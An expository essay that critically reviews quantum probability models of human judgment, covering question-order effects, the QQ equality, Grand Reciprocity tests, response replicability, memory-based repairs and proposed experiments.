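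The usual comparison is fair in one sense, because it uses each theory's standard rule for the state after a measurement. A quantum modeller only has to specify how likely each answer is in each state, and the standard rule then gives the state afterwards. The standard classical rule is that the state stays the same. Tull and Ozawa note that models that use these rules usually need fewer parameters than arbitrary instruments. A quantum model that gets the disturbance to the state from a general rule has an advantage over a classical model that needs extra numbers to describe it.

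But the classical rule is only a convention. It suits a thermometer that barely affects what it measures, and classical probability does not imply that asking someone about Clinton has as little effect on them. Quantum modellers cannot keep entirely to their own standard rule either, because two projective measurements in sequence do not, in general, amount to a single projective measurement. A theory of long sequences therefore needs more general instruments. A fair test would compare the projective model with classical models that also allow disturbance and have about as many parameters.

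### Joint decisions about separate aspects

A sequence of answers cannot exclude all classical models, so Tull and Ozawa suggest using joint decisions, in which a person judges two separate aspects of a stimulus at once. The model divides the mental state into two parts, and each judgment acts only on its own part. The answers must satisfy the CHSH inequality if the model is classical, but can violate it if the two parts form an entangled quantum system.

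The division is essential. Tull and Ozawa also prove that if the joint decision is treated as two questions in sequence, a classical model can again reproduce any data that satisfy no-signalling, even when the two questions commute. The state records the first answer, and the second answer can depend on that record. A violation of CHSH therefore excludes classical models only if neither judgment can depend on a change in the state caused by the other. Without that assumption, it excludes only Bayesian models, which order effects already exclude.

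The data would have to meet four conditions:

- The task really does consist of two decisions about separate aspects. Ideally, asking the two questions one after the other would produce no order effect.
- The answers satisfy no-signalling.
- The answers violate the CHSH inequality.
- The violation is no larger than quantum theory allows.

The first three would exclude every classical model with separate parts. The fourth allows a quantum one but does not guarantee it, although Tull and Ozawa say it does. Suppose the answers to $A_1$ always match those to both $B_1$ and $B_2$. In a quantum model with separate parts, $B_1$ and $B_2$ must then have the same correlation with $A_2$. If those correlations were instead 0.4 and −0.4, the CHSH sum would be 2.8, below the quantum limit of 2.83, but no such model would fit.

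Tull and Ozawa tentatively propose an experiment in which people watch a video. Each participant answers one question about the sound ("Is it loud?" or "Is it far away?") and one about the image ("Is it red?" or "Is it natural?"), which gives four combinations of questions. No-signalling requires that the same share of participants call the sound loud whether the image question is about redness or naturalness. To come near the quantum limit, the two answers would have to match about 85% of the time in three of the combinations and 15% in the fourth.

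There is no obvious reason for a participant's answers to match so closely. Using different videos, some loud and red and others quiet and grey, would create correlations, but correlations that come from the videos could not violate CHSH by themselves. Experimenters can get strong correlations by telling people to make their answers fit together, as in the Snow Queen study, but the two decisions are then no longer separate.

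No-signalling is difficult to satisfy for a related reason. A question directs attention and hints at what interests the experimenter. Someone asked whether an image looks natural may start to wonder whether the video is staged, and may listen to the sound differently. The violation is comparatively mild in the wind-direction experiment by Aerts's group, but even there, 38% of participants chose north-east over south-west when the other choice was between north and south, and 55% did when it was between east and west.

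Sampling error is a smaller obstacle. With 500 people in each of the four groups, chance differences would add about 0.2 to the measured direct influences even if no-signalling held exactly. The largest possible quantum violation is 0.83, so a strong effect would still be visible.

Data that met all four conditions would be remarkable, but a critic could still dispute the first. No-signalling would support the claim that one person's two judgments are separate, but it wouldn't prove it, since influences between them might cancel out in the totals. Such data also wouldn't require quantum physics in the brain. Tull and Ozawa point to work by Khrennikov and Yamada (2025) on how an ordinary network of neurons might produce violations of this kind.

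## Tests that the quantum models failed, and the repairs

Besides the QQ equality, the projective quantum model implies several other equalities if each answer is a single line in the belief space. Most surveys violate these other equalities. The model also cannot produce an order effect if people repeat their earlier answer when they are asked a question again, and adding dimensions does not solve this problem. Quantum modellers have responded to these failures by adding dimensions to the model and, more recently, a memory.

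### The Grand Reciprocity equations

If each answer is a line, the probability of yes to B after yes to A is, as in the two-dimensional example, the squared cosine of the angle between the two "yes" lines (with complex coordinates, the squared size of an inner product). The angle is the same from either side, so

$$p(B_y\mid A_y)=p(A_y\mid B_y),$$

and the same goes for every other pair of answers. This is the law of reciprocity, to which Wang and Busemeyer traced the QQ equality. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, worked out everything that it implies. Since yes and no to one question add up to one,

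$$p(B_y\mid A_y)=1-p(B_n\mid A_y)=1-p(A_y\mid B_n)=p(A_n\mid B_n).$$

Applying reciprocity to the last term gives what they call the Grand Reciprocity equations:

$$p(B_y\mid A_y)=p(A_y\mid B_y)=p(B_n\mid A_n)=p(A_n\mid B_n).$$

These equations imply the QQ equality, because if $c$ is the common value, a share $c$ of respondents give the same answer to both questions, whichever question comes first. But data can satisfy the QQ equality and still violate these equations.

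In the Clinton and Gore poll, the four frequencies should all be equal, but with Clinton as A they are 92%, 74%, 62% and 89%.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the one-line model's equations on the 72 data sets that had supported the QQ equality in 2014. For each data set, they made all six pairwise comparisons of the four conditional frequencies and corrected the significance levels for the number of tests. At least one comparison failed in 65 of the 72 data sets, and the typical data set failed four. If the equations were true, chance would have produced about four failing data sets at most. The other seven show no significant order effect (the smallest $p$-value is 0.17), so a classical model with one joint distribution would fit them and the one-line model isn't needed.

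Many of these failures have little to do with question order. In 26 surveys, Pew asked whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. In 24 of them, data from one question order are enough to reject the equations, because the share of approvers who were satisfied differed from the share of disapprovers who were dissatisfied. Such differences are common in opinion data, and two pairs of perpendicular lines in a plane cannot represent them.

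Boyer-Kassem and colleagues also applied the test to a model by Conte and co-workers (2009) of how people see ambiguous drawings. This model exists only in a one-line version. One of the six comparisons failed ($p=0.029$), but the two groups had 52 and 64 students, too few for the test to be reliable.

They argue that the equations must hold in a survey even if the angle between the lines differs from person to person, because the equations hold for each person and averaging preserves equalities. This claim is too strong, because a survey does not weight everyone's conditional probabilities equally. People count towards the frequency of "yes to B after yes to A" only if they say yes to A. Suppose that half the public always says yes to both questions, and the other half always says no to A and yes to B. Each half fits a one-line model, with angles of 0 and 90 degrees. In the survey, everyone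 who says yes to A says yes to B, but only half of those who say yes to B say yes to A. The 65 failures therefore refute one-line models in which everyone has the same angle, but do not rule out those in which the angle varies between people.

### The conjunction fallacy

The same kind of projection is supposed to explain the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read a short description of a woman named Linda and then rate "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". In the quantum account, people consider "feminist" first and then "bank teller", and thinking of Linda as a feminist moves the belief vector closer to "bank teller".

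Tull and Ozawa reproduce a two-dimensional version of the model from Busemeyer and Bruza's textbook. "Bank teller" alone has a probability of 0.024, while "feminist" followed by "bank teller" has a probability of 0.093. The model therefore produces the fallacy, but reciprocity gives it odd consequences. In the model, a person who has decided that Linda is a feminist thinks she is a bank teller with probability 0.095. A person who has decided that she is a bank teller must then think she is a feminist with the same low probability, although "feminist" started at 0.97. A person who has decided that she is not a feminist becomes 90% sure that she is a bank teller.

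A model with more dimensions can avoid these numbers. It cannot avoid an order effect, because "yes, yes" with B first is never more probable than yes to B alone:

$$p(B_yA_y)\le p(B_y)<p(A_yB_y).$$

The second inequality is the fallacy. If the model's probabilities apply to people who answer the questions one after the other, the order effect must be at least as large as the fallacy, so at least seven percentage points for Linda.

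Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci ran this kind of test in their other 2016 paper, *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*. They asked people the component questions one after the other, in both orders, and reported answers that contradicted the quantum models' predictions. They concluded that the quantum account of the fallacy probably fails. Its advocates could reply that estimating the probability of a conjunction is a different task from answering two yes-or-no questions, but this reply would weaken their claim that one set of principles covers both.

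### What the extra dimensions cost

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, reply that the Grand Reciprocity tests concern only "toy" models. The models they actually use represent each answer with many dimensions, so reciprocity need not hold. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues had already shown how it can fail, with an example in which "yes to A" is a line and "yes to B" is a plane at 45 degrees to it. After yes to A, the probability of yes to B is one half. But after yes to B, the belief vector can lie anywhere in the plane, including at right angles to the line, in which case the probability of yes to A is zero.

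The reply is correct, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept it. They say their results rule out only the simplest version, and the success of the QQ equality is a reason to look for a larger one. But the larger model predicts less. The one-line model makes four conditional frequencies equal, which fixes three of the six independent frequencies in a split poll. The larger model fixes only one, because its extra dimensions remove the constraints that the surveys contradict.

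A nineteenth-century theorem of Camille Jordan implies that any two projections divide the space into perpendicular parts of one or two dimensions each, and neither projection mixes these parts. Every projective model of two yes-or-no questions is therefore equivalent to a population of people who each use a model of at most two dimensions, with angles that may differ from person to person. The higher-dimensional model is thus equivalent to the mixed population that the Grand Reciprocity tests do not rule out.

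This makes it easy to fit the Clinton and Gore poll. Suppose that 78.2% of the public have fixed opinions: 46.1% trust both men, 1.8% only Clinton, 9.6% only Gore and 20.7% neither. The other 21.8% have axes 45 degrees apart and a belief vector that gives a 26% chance of yes to Clinton and a 94% chance of yes to Gore when each is asked about first. This population matches all eight figures in the poll to within about a tenth of a percentage point. An angle of 30 degrees fits just as well with adjusted shares. The poll cannot determine the angle, so a good fit confirms only the QQ equality.

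Boyer-Kassem and colleagues ask for a reason to believe in the added dimensions. When several dimensions correspond to one result in physics, physicists usually explain them by a symmetry and can separate them by experiment. For example, a magnetic field splits states of different spin that had the same energy. The psychological counterpart would be a set of more basic questions whose answers are each represented by a single line. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest something similar for emotions, representing the most elementary emotions as lines and a general one such as happiness as a larger subspace. If such elementary questions exist, the Grand Reciprocity equations must hold for them, and researchers could test any quantum model at that level. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues admit that these questions may be hard to find.

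### The problem of the repeated question

A poll that asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again would help determine the angle between the axes. If the axes were 45 degrees apart, each person in the changeable 21.8% would have a one-half chance of changing their answer about Clinton, so about 11% of the whole sample would change. At 30 degrees, about 8% would.

*Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) raises a problem about repeated questions. The research group included both Busemeyer and his critic Dzhafarov. Suppose people say that Clinton is honest, answer the question about Gore, and are then asked about Clinton again. Many psychologists would expect almost all of them to give the same answer, because they recognise the question and nothing has happened to change their minds. This repetition of the first answer is called response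 replicability.

The group claims only that people repeat their answers to a large class of questions. Someone who wants a chocolate bar may no longer want it after being asked about losing weight. In perception experiments, people often contradict themselves because they can't tell when they are seeing a faint line they have already judged. But the group thinks people would repeat their answers to the questions in Moore's polls, which show order effects.

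In a projective model these two facts cannot both hold. Let $P$ and $Q$ again be the projections onto yes to A and yes to B, and $\psi$ the belief vector. If the person never changes an answer to A, two sequences must have probability zero:

- Yes to A, yes to B, no to A. This requires $(I-P)QP\psi=0$, so $QP\psi=PQP\psi$.
- No to A, yes to B, yes to A. This requires $PQ(I-P)\psi=0$, so $PQ\psi=PQP\psi$.

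Together they give

$$QP\psi=PQ\psi .$$

The squared length of the left side is the probability of "yes, yes" when A comes first, and that of the right side is the same probability when B comes first. The other three pairs of answers work in the same way, so the joint frequencies are equal in both orders and there is no order effect. The argument applies to each person's own belief vector and allows any number of dimensions, so neither a mixed population nor a larger space gets round it. (Tull and Ozawa prove a similar result for projections that give replicability for every belief vector. The original proof requires it to survive small changes in the vector.)

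A more general type of quantum measurement, the positive-operator-valued measure, does not help in its usual form. It allows someone who has just said yes to say no if asked again immediately. Khrennikov and colleagues show that if people always repeat their answer when the same question follows immediately, the measurement must be an ordinary projection.

One could reply that people repeat their answers because they remember them and want to be consistent. Khrennikov and colleagues anticipate this reply and ask why memory does not interfere in the cases where the quantum model works. They also ask why, if memory and the wish for consistency can explain repeated answers, they should not be used to explain order effects too, which would make the quantum model unnecessary.

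### Three types of person

Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov made the first repair by replacing projections with more general quantum instruments. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* combined order effects with replicability. The review *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) recounts that a later paper added the QQ equality. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) compare the Ozawa-Khrennikov model with two later ones in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision*.

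In the Ozawa-Khrennikov model everyone arrives with a definite opinion on both questions. Everyone also belongs to one of three types, which differ in what happens to the other opinion after an answer. For independent people it stays as it was. Contrasting people change it, if necessary, to the opposite of the answer they have just given, and agreeing people change it to match. (The original numbers the types 0, 1 and 2.)

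Ruth, a hypothetical respondent, distrusts Clinton, trusts Gore and is of the agreeing type. When asked about Clinton, she says no, and her opinion of Gore changes to match. She then says no to Gore as well. Because her two opinions now agree, nothing changes, and she says no again when the Clinton question returns. If the interviewer had begun with Gore, she would have said yes to Gore, yes to Clinton and yes to Gore again. She never contradicts herself within an interview, but her answers depend entirely on which question comes first.

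The QQ equality holds because question order doesn't affect whether a person's two answers match. Agreeing people give the same answer to both questions, contrasting people give opposite answers, and independent people give the same answer if their opinions on the two questions match.

Ozawa and Khrennikov found shares of the twelve possible kinds of respondent that fit the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75%. There is a good deal of room in the model, since twelve shares that add up to one leave eleven free numbers for six independent frequencies. Six kinds of respondent are enough:

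| Initial opinions | Type | Share | Says yes to, when Clinton comes first | Says yes to, when Gore comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts both | Independent | 49.0% | Both | Both |
| Trusts only Clinton | Independent | 2.4% | Clinton only | Clinton only |
| Trusts only Gore | Independent | 17.7% | Gore only | Gore only |
| Trusts neither | Independent | 21.4% | Neither | Neither |
| Trusts only Gore | Agreeing | 7.4% | Neither | Both |
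| Trusts both | Contrasting | 2.1% | Clinton only | Gore only |

Adding up the rows gives every figure in the poll to within 0.2 percentage points. When Gore comes first, for example, the 49.0% and the 7.4% that includes Ruth add up to 56.4% who say yes to both, compared with 56.25% in the poll.

### The same model without quantum theory

Nothing in that table is quantum. In the original presentation, each person's mental state is one of twelve perpendicular vectors. Multiplying these twelve dimensions by the four that record responses gives 48 in all. But as Busemeyer and colleagues observe, the model's operations only exchange one of these vectors for another, so they never put anyone into a superposition. The model allows people to start in one, but its predictions are then the same as if each person had started in a definite state.

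Tull and Ozawa therefore rewrite it as a classical model. Let a person's state be $(a,b,t)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two opinions and $t$ is the type. Asked question A, the person answers $a$, and the state changes by a fixed rule:

$$(a,b,t)\to(a,b',t),\qquad b'=\begin{cases}b & \text{if } t=0\\ \text{the opposite of } a & \text{if } t=1\\ a & \text{if } t=2.\end{cases}$$

Question B works the same way with the two opinions exchanged. The rule is deterministic, so the only probabilities are the shares of the population that start in each state. Replicability holds for every type. After A and then B, the first opinion is still $a$, because it is unchanged for independent people, the opposite of the opposite of $a$ for contrasting people, and a copy of a copy of $a$ for agreeing people.

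This model also closely resembles the repeat-choice trees of Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder, in which respondents likewise report a private opinion, repeat their first answer or give its opposite. The main difference is that which of these they do is usually random in the trees, while here it depends on the person. So the first quantum model to combine order effects, replicability and the QQ equality turned out to be a version of the leading classical one. This is more informative than the general theorem that some classical model fits any such sequence, because this classical model is small and makes psychological sense.

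The Ozawa-Khrennikov model also drops the original quantum explanation of order effects, which was that the projections for the two questions do not commute. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* points out that they do commute in this model. In the model, everyone has an opinion on both questions before the interview begins, and the order effect comes only from the updating.

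### Two models with a memory

The second model, by Busemeyer, keeps the projections and adds a record of past answers. Ruth now has a belief vector instead of two settled opinions. When she says no to Clinton, her vector moves to the subspace for that answer and her memory stores the "no". She then says yes to Gore, which moves the vector again and adds a "yes" to the record. When she is asked about Clinton again, she answers from her current belief vector if she is a judgement-based respondent. If each answer is represented by a single line, and the lines for Clinton and Gore are 45 degrees apart, she is as likely to say yes as no. If she is memory-based, she looks up her first answer and says no.

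The memory has no effect until a question is repeated, so the first two answers have the same probabilities as in the projective model, and the QQ equality still holds. In the memory model, Ruth's belief may also no longer match what she says. She remembers distrusting Clinton and repeats it, although her belief vector now leaves the question open. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that real people may also repeat an opinion they have begun to doubt. An experiment could look for this by asking people how confident they are in the repeated answer.

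The memory model's weakness is that the proportion of memory-based people is a free parameter. If 11% of judgement-based respondents would change their answer, the model can fit any rate of change from zero to 11%. Repeating the question would otherwise be a strict test of the projections, but it tests very little unless researchers can identify the memory-based people in some other way.

In the third model, proposed in the 2025 paper, memory works the same way for everyone. Each question has a slot that contains "yes", "no" or nothing. When the interviewer first asks Ruth about Clinton, the slot is empty, so she answers from her belief vector and fills the slot with "no". She does the same for Gore. When the interviewer asks about Clinton again, the slot is full, so she says no without consulting her belief vector, which stays where the Gore question left it. This model uses the same instrument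 every time a question is asked, whereas the memory model needs a separate operation for a question that a memory-based person has already heard.

| | Three types | Memory-based and judgement-based people | Memory slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions before the interview | Definite on both questions | A belief vector | A belief vector |
| Cause of the order effect | An answer changes the other opinion | Projections that do not commute | Projections that do not commute |
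| A, then B, then A again | Everyone repeats | Some people may change | Everyone repeats |

As published, the slot model has a serious flaw that is missing from its comparison with the other two models. Its belief vector lies in a two-dimensional space, with one line for each answer, so the first two answers must satisfy the Grand Reciprocity equations. Of the 72 data sets, 65 violate these equations, including the Clinton and Gore poll. A larger belief space would fix this, but it would have the drawback already described.

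Even with that change, the quantum part of the model adds little when there are only two questions. Each person gives a fresh answer to each question and repeats it from then on. The classical model in which the state records "yes", "no" or "not yet asked" for each politician makes the same predictions for every sequence of the two questions, provided it is given the right probabilities for the fresh answers. The belief vector only restricts those probabilities, mainly through the QQ equality. To add more, the quantum model would have to predict the answers to a third question from the answers to the first two.

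Neither memory model fully resolves the questions that Khrennikov and colleagues raised. In both, Ruth remembers what she said about Clinton, but that memory influences her only if someone repeats the Clinton question word for word, not when she is asked about Gore. But a wish to be consistent with an earlier answer is the usual explanation of several order effects, including the one with the Communist reporters. A theory in which memory affects answers to repeated questions needs to explain why it doesn't affect answers to related ones.

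### What general instruments predict

Tull and Ozawa note that general instruments, whether classical or quantum, may satisfy or violate the QQ equality. A small change to the three-type model shows this. Suppose the 7.4% of people like Ruth never carry an answer about Gore over to Clinton, and carry an answer about Clinton over to Gore only if they have not yet answered the Gore question. They then say no to both when Clinton comes first, but yes to Gore and no to Clinton when Gore comes first. The total of matching answers therefore differs by 7.4 percentage points between the two orders, more than the 5.5 needed for a significant violation in the Gallup poll. The new model has to record whether these people have already answered the Gore question, so one of them asked about Gore, Clinton and Gore again says yes, no and yes. The model still has order effects and perfect replicability, and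 it is just as acceptable as a quantum instrument.

The survey evidence for the equality therefore supports the projective model, but not the wider theory of instruments, which would also have been compatible with the opposite result. Ozawa and Khrennikov keep the equality by assuming that a person's type works the same way in both directions, and critics have said that the classical trees build in the equality through a similar assumption. The two memory models have a better claim to the equality because they still use projections to determine first answers. Busemeyer and colleagues recognize the danger of building in the equality, and say that more types could be added to the Ozawa-Khrennikov model so that people sometimes change their answers, but only in a way that preserves the equality without adjusting any parameters.

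*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* proposes a model outside quantum theory, in which the measurement itself changes in response to the answers already given. The model can produce order effects together with full replicability or partial replicability, where people only sometimes repeat their earlier answers. It can also satisfy the QQ equality, which is further evidence that the equality is not unique to quantum theory.

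### How little is known about repeated answers

All of these repairs are meant to account for replicability, the claim that people repeat their earlier answer when asked a question again, but nobody has established that they do. Khrennikov and colleagues wrote in 2014 that replicability was "almost certain", adding the "almost" because they knew of no systematic study. *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (2016) said it still awaited clear experimental confirmation. *Quantum-like modeling in biology with open quantum systems and instruments* states that respondents in the Clinton and Gore poll repeat their original answer with probability one, but the poll cannot show this because Gallup asked each respondent each question only once. In 2025, Busemeyer and colleagues wrote that there was "very scant evidence" even that people repeat an answer when the same question follows immediately.

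Busemeyer and Wang ran the one direct experiment on questions with known order effects. They recruited 325 people online and gave them 12 pairs of issues, such as approval of President Obama and satisfaction with the state of the country. Each person rated issue A from 0 to 100 with a slider, then issue B, then A again. To make the first rating harder to remember, people also had to memorise a three-digit number with each of the first two ratings.

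Busemeyer and Wang found that people's ratings of A changed. The standard deviation of each person's changes over the 12 issues averaged about 10 points, but it was below 3.5 for a quarter of the people and above 15 for another quarter. They also found that the more weakly the ratings of A and B were correlated, the more weakly the two ratings of A were correlated with each other. Their quantum model had predicted this, because in the model a question that differs more from A disturbs the belief about A more.

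They concluded that the results support the quantum prediction and contradict the expectation of replicability, but the experiment is not a fair test of replicability. Before people rated A the second time, the screen reminded them that they had just thought about B and asked what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT". This encouraged them to reconsider, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that the results are controversial for this reason. A slider with 101 positions is also hard to set twice in the same place, even for someone whose opinion has not changed.

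Busemeyer and Wang had no group that rated A twice without B in between. They feared that such people would recall their first rating, and that the shorter interval would make the comparison unfair. But without some control, we can't tell how much of the change between the two ratings of A was caused by B. Across issues, the correlation between A and B rises and falls with the correlation between the two ratings of A, but random error could also produce this pattern. If people rate some issues less reliably than others, error will lower both correlations on those issues.

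They calculate that an opinion has only a 10% chance of crossing from one side of the scale to the other, even when B differs from A as much as their model allows, so yes-or-no answers should rarely change. This is close to the 8% to 11% in the two projective fits to the Clinton and Gore poll. The dispute over replicability is therefore about whether the share of people who change their answers is zero or about a tenth, and casual observation is not enough to tell which.

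A suitable experiment would use yes-or-no questions with a large and well-established order effect, in neutral wording, and divide people at random into three groups. One group would answer A twice in a row. Another would answer A, then an unrelated question that has no order effect with A, then A again after the same interval. The last would answer A, B and A. The possible explanations predict different patterns of change:

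| Share who change their answer to A | A, A | A, unrelated question, A | A, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict replicability | None | None | None |
| Projective model | None | None | Some |
| Random error in answering | Some | About the same | About the same |

If 5% of people changed their answer after the unrelated question and 13% after B, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Further groups should answer A and B once each, some with A first and others with B first, to confirm the order effect in the same population. At the end, the experimenters should ask everyone what they had answered the first time. The memory model implies that only people who judged the question afresh change their minds. It would be evidence against the model if people who clearly remembered their first answer, and were trying to repeat it, changed as often as those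 who had forgotten.

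## Whether fitting and predicting amount to explaining

Each repair to the projective model let it fit more data but made it predict less. Whether the model still explains anything depends on what an explanation should do. A model might be expected to rule out some outcomes that could have occurred, or to predict new results with few adjustable parameters. Psychologists also want to know what happens in a person's mind between the question and the answer. Quantum modellers care most that one principle covers findings that otherwise need separate theories.

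Much of this argument took place in one 2013 issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Pothos and Busemeyer argued for the quantum models in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, which the journal printed with 34 commentaries and a reply.

### What the models forbid

Kaznatcheev and Shultz call quantum probability a framework rather than a theory, because every example in the target article fits results that psychologists already knew. They also recommend a more general version, which physicists use for systems that interact with their surroundings. That version includes every classical Markov chain as a special case, so it allows anything that such a chain allows. Classical probability as a whole is no stricter. As long as later questions do not affect earlier answers, some classical model with state change will fit any sequence of answers, so only particular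 models, quantum or classical, rule out any results.

Pothos and Busemeyer replied that the quantum models in use satisfy a restriction called double stochasticity. In a table of the probabilities of moving from one set of answers to another, each column must add up to one, as well as each row. The two-dimensional model of the face experiment failed on the wide faces because of this restriction. The four-dimensional model also satisfies it for its four axes, but there it no longer links the two attack rates.

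Hampton, a psychologist who studies how people combine concepts, found a more important restriction. A projection can never lengthen a vector, so "A and then B" can never be more probable than A alone. The model for Linda can therefore make "feminist and bank teller" more probable than "bank teller", but not more probable than both "bank teller" and "feminist". Yet people do rate some combined concepts above both of their parts. For example, some think a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish.

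In their reply, Pothos and Busemeyer argued that a guppy is a pet fish by definition, so its vector already lies in the subspace for "pet fish" and the probability is one. They admitted that this solution is trivial, and pointed to a model by Aerts that explains the effect but has a different structure. Their 2022 review nevertheless lists the pet fish effect among the findings they credit to the same principles as the Linda effect. The guppy effect contradicts the Linda model and counts as a success for the programme only because the programme has more than one model.

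Tentori and Crupi raised another case. People think a Russian woman is more likely to live in New York and be an interpreter than to live in New York and not be one. The two-dimensional quantum model appears to get this wrong. Pothos and Busemeyer reply with a three-dimensional example, using hand-picked vectors, in which the two probabilities are 0.0065 and 0.0043. (They represent "not an interpreter" by a line, but it should be the whole plane at right angles to "interpreter". Using the plane lowers the second figure to 0.0033, so the example still works.) They deny that the number of dimensions is a free parameter, because the information in the problem determines how many are required. That would be a good defence if they had fixed the number before seeing the judgments, but here they added the third dimension after two had failed.

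The classical models have the same weakness, but in different assumptions. Repeat-choice trees rule out a change in the total of matching answers only because their designers made answers depart from private opinions equally often in both orders.

### Phases that describe the data

Reinhard Blutner, who builds quantum models himself, objects in *Quantum mechanics meets cognitive science* (2010) to another kind of freedom, the freedom to add arbitrary parameters such as phases. He argues that adding them seems to lower a model's explanatory value. He thinks the quantum approach probably describes cognition better than classical approaches, but is less sure that it explains more.

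Data that Aerts and colleagues reprint in their commentary illustrate the objection. Hampton had measured how well 24 foods exemplify "fruits", "vegetables" and "fruits or vegetables". The figures are relative, so each column adds up to one. A quantum model can treat "fruits or vegetables" as an equal superposition of the two concepts. If a food's figures for fruit and vegetable are $a$ and $b$, its figure for the combination is then

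$$\frac{a+b}{2}+\sqrt{ab}\,\cos\theta .$$

| Food | Fruits | Vegetables | Average | Fruits or vegetables | Phase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.0140 | 0.0545 | 0.0343 | 0.0604 | 19° |
| Coconut | 0.0755 | 0.0125 | 0.0440 | 0.0604 | 58° |
| Elderberry | 0.1138 | 0.0170 | 0.0654 | 0.0480 | 113° |

Some phase works for each of the 24 foods, so the formula fits perfectly. But it uses 24 phases to fit 24 figures, and knowing the mushroom's phase does not help predict the elderberry's. The formula does impose limits, so the mushroom could not have scored below 0.007 or above 0.062. Within those limits, it converts each figure into an angle.

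The phase fitted to the face data has the same problem. In 2017 Moreira and Wichert tried to solve it by calculating the phase instead of fitting it, using a quantum-like network that ties the interference to how similar the images are. Blutner's objection also does not affect the QQ equality. Behme doubts that the examples in the target article need quantum theory, because none of them needs complex numbers. For question order, not needing them is an advantage, because a model that uses only real numbers has no adjustable phases and still implies the equality.

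In 2013 Blutner proposed a different way to make the formalism explanatory. Blutner and beim Graben derive it from general assumptions about what happens when someone answers a question, instead of fitting it to data. They assume, for example, that asking a question twice in a row has the same effect as asking it once, and that a "yes" leaves the state unchanged if "yes" was already certain. Together with some more technical assumptions, these imply that the possible answers have the structure of subspaces and that the probabilities are squared lengths. They conclude that quantum probability is close to a conceptual necessity, and that probabilities are classical only if no question ever changes the state.

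This argument rules out the best classical explanation by assumption. In the three-type model, Ruth is already certain that she distrusts Clinton, yet saying so changes her opinion of Gore. This violates the condition that a certain answer leaves the state unchanged. Nothing about Ruth is incoherent, and a wish to be consistent could easily have this effect on a real person. The derivation is still useful because it shows which psychological assumptions lead to projections, and some of those assumptions can be tested.

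### Predictions made in advance

Quantum models have predicted new results, which is the best evidence that they do more than redescribe known ones. In their 2022 review, Pothos and Busemeyer list several such predictions besides the QQ equality.

One concerns a defendant whom people at first presume innocent. They read a series of pieces of evidence, and Yearsley and Pothos (2016) varied how often they had to give a judgment along the way. In the quantum model, evidence turns the belief vector from "innocent" towards "guilty", and each judgment of "innocent" projects it back to where it started. Suppose all the evidence together would turn the vector through 90 degrees. With $n$ equally spaced judgments, the chance that a person says "innocent" every time is

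$$\left[\cos^2\!\left(\frac{90^\circ}{n}\right)\right]^n .$$

In the quantum model, the probability that a person keeps their initial opinion through every judgment is zero for a single judgment at the end, 25% for two judgments, 42% for three and 66% for six. Frequent questions should therefore slow a change of opinion. Physicists call the corresponding effect in atoms the quantum Zeno effect. Yearsley and Pothos found this slowing in their participants, and a Bayesian updating model could not reproduce it.

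A classical model in which giving a judgment changes a person's state could also predict that more frequent judgments lead to fewer changes of mind. Suppose that people who say "innocent" commit themselves to that view and start weighing the evidence afresh, and that their chance of switching grows with the square of the evidence they have read since. Halving the amount of evidence between judgments then cuts the chance of switching at each one to a quarter, so twice as many judgments produce about half as many switches. If the chance grew in proportion to the evidence, extra judgments would make almost no difference. The square follows from the quantum model's projection rule, whereas the classical modeller has to assume it. That is a point in favour of the quantum model, but the experiment compared it only with a model in which giving a judgment has no effect.

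Kaznatcheev and Shultz objected that under the Schrödinger equation a closed system eventually returns almost exactly to its earlier state, so someone who deliberated for long enough would end up back where they began. Kvam and colleagues (2020) treated this as another prediction to test. They asked people to choose between two restaurant coupons and to rate their preference at several moments. Pothos and Busemeyer report that the preferences swung back and forth, as a quantum model predicted, and that making an early choice affected the later ratings.

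The usual Markov models of decision predict steady movement towards one option, but according to the same review they can produce repeated reversals when options differ in several respects. These coupons differed in quality, price and distance. If people considered quality first, then price, then distance, their average preference could swing as their attention shifted. A cleaner test would use coupons that differed only in price.

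Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Yet in two experiments by Basieva and colleagues (2017), participants put a suspect's probability of guilt at or near zero and later thought the same person probably guilty. In a quantum model, a judgment about someone else can turn the belief vector so that it is no longer at right angles to "guilty". A Bayesian model with a very small starting probability did not account for such a large change. If the starting probability were one in a thousand, reaching even odds would take evidence about a thousand times more likely if the suspect were guilty than if she were innocent. A simpler explanation is that people who say "zero" mean "I have no reason to suspect her", and reconsider when they get one.

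The model does not make all of the strange predictions that critics attribute to it. Newell, van Ravenzwaaij and Donkin imagine asking someone whether each of a series of presidents was honest. Each projection shortens the belief vector, so they conclude that after about ten questions nobody would believe in any president's honesty, even Lincoln's. But the squared length is the probability of having said yes to every president so far, which falls in classical theory too, just as ten heads in a row are less likely than one. To calculate the probability of the next answer given the earlier ones, one first rescales the vector to length one, so the earlier shortening does not lower the probability of a yes about Lincoln.

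Their other criticism is stronger. To predict whether people will judge suicide or homicide the more likely cause of death, and how the order of the two questions will affect their answers, a modeller must first decide whether the questions are compatible and where the belief vector starts. Even the direction of the prediction depends on these decisions.

### Comparisons with rival models

A good fit is weak evidence for a model that could have fitted almost any data. Many recent comparisons therefore use the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the observed data were under each model, averaged over the parameter values the model allows. A flexible model spreads its probability over many results, so each one gets less. If one model allows ten equally likely outcomes and another allows only two of them, also equally likely, the Bayes factor favours the stricter model by five to one when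 either of those two occurs.

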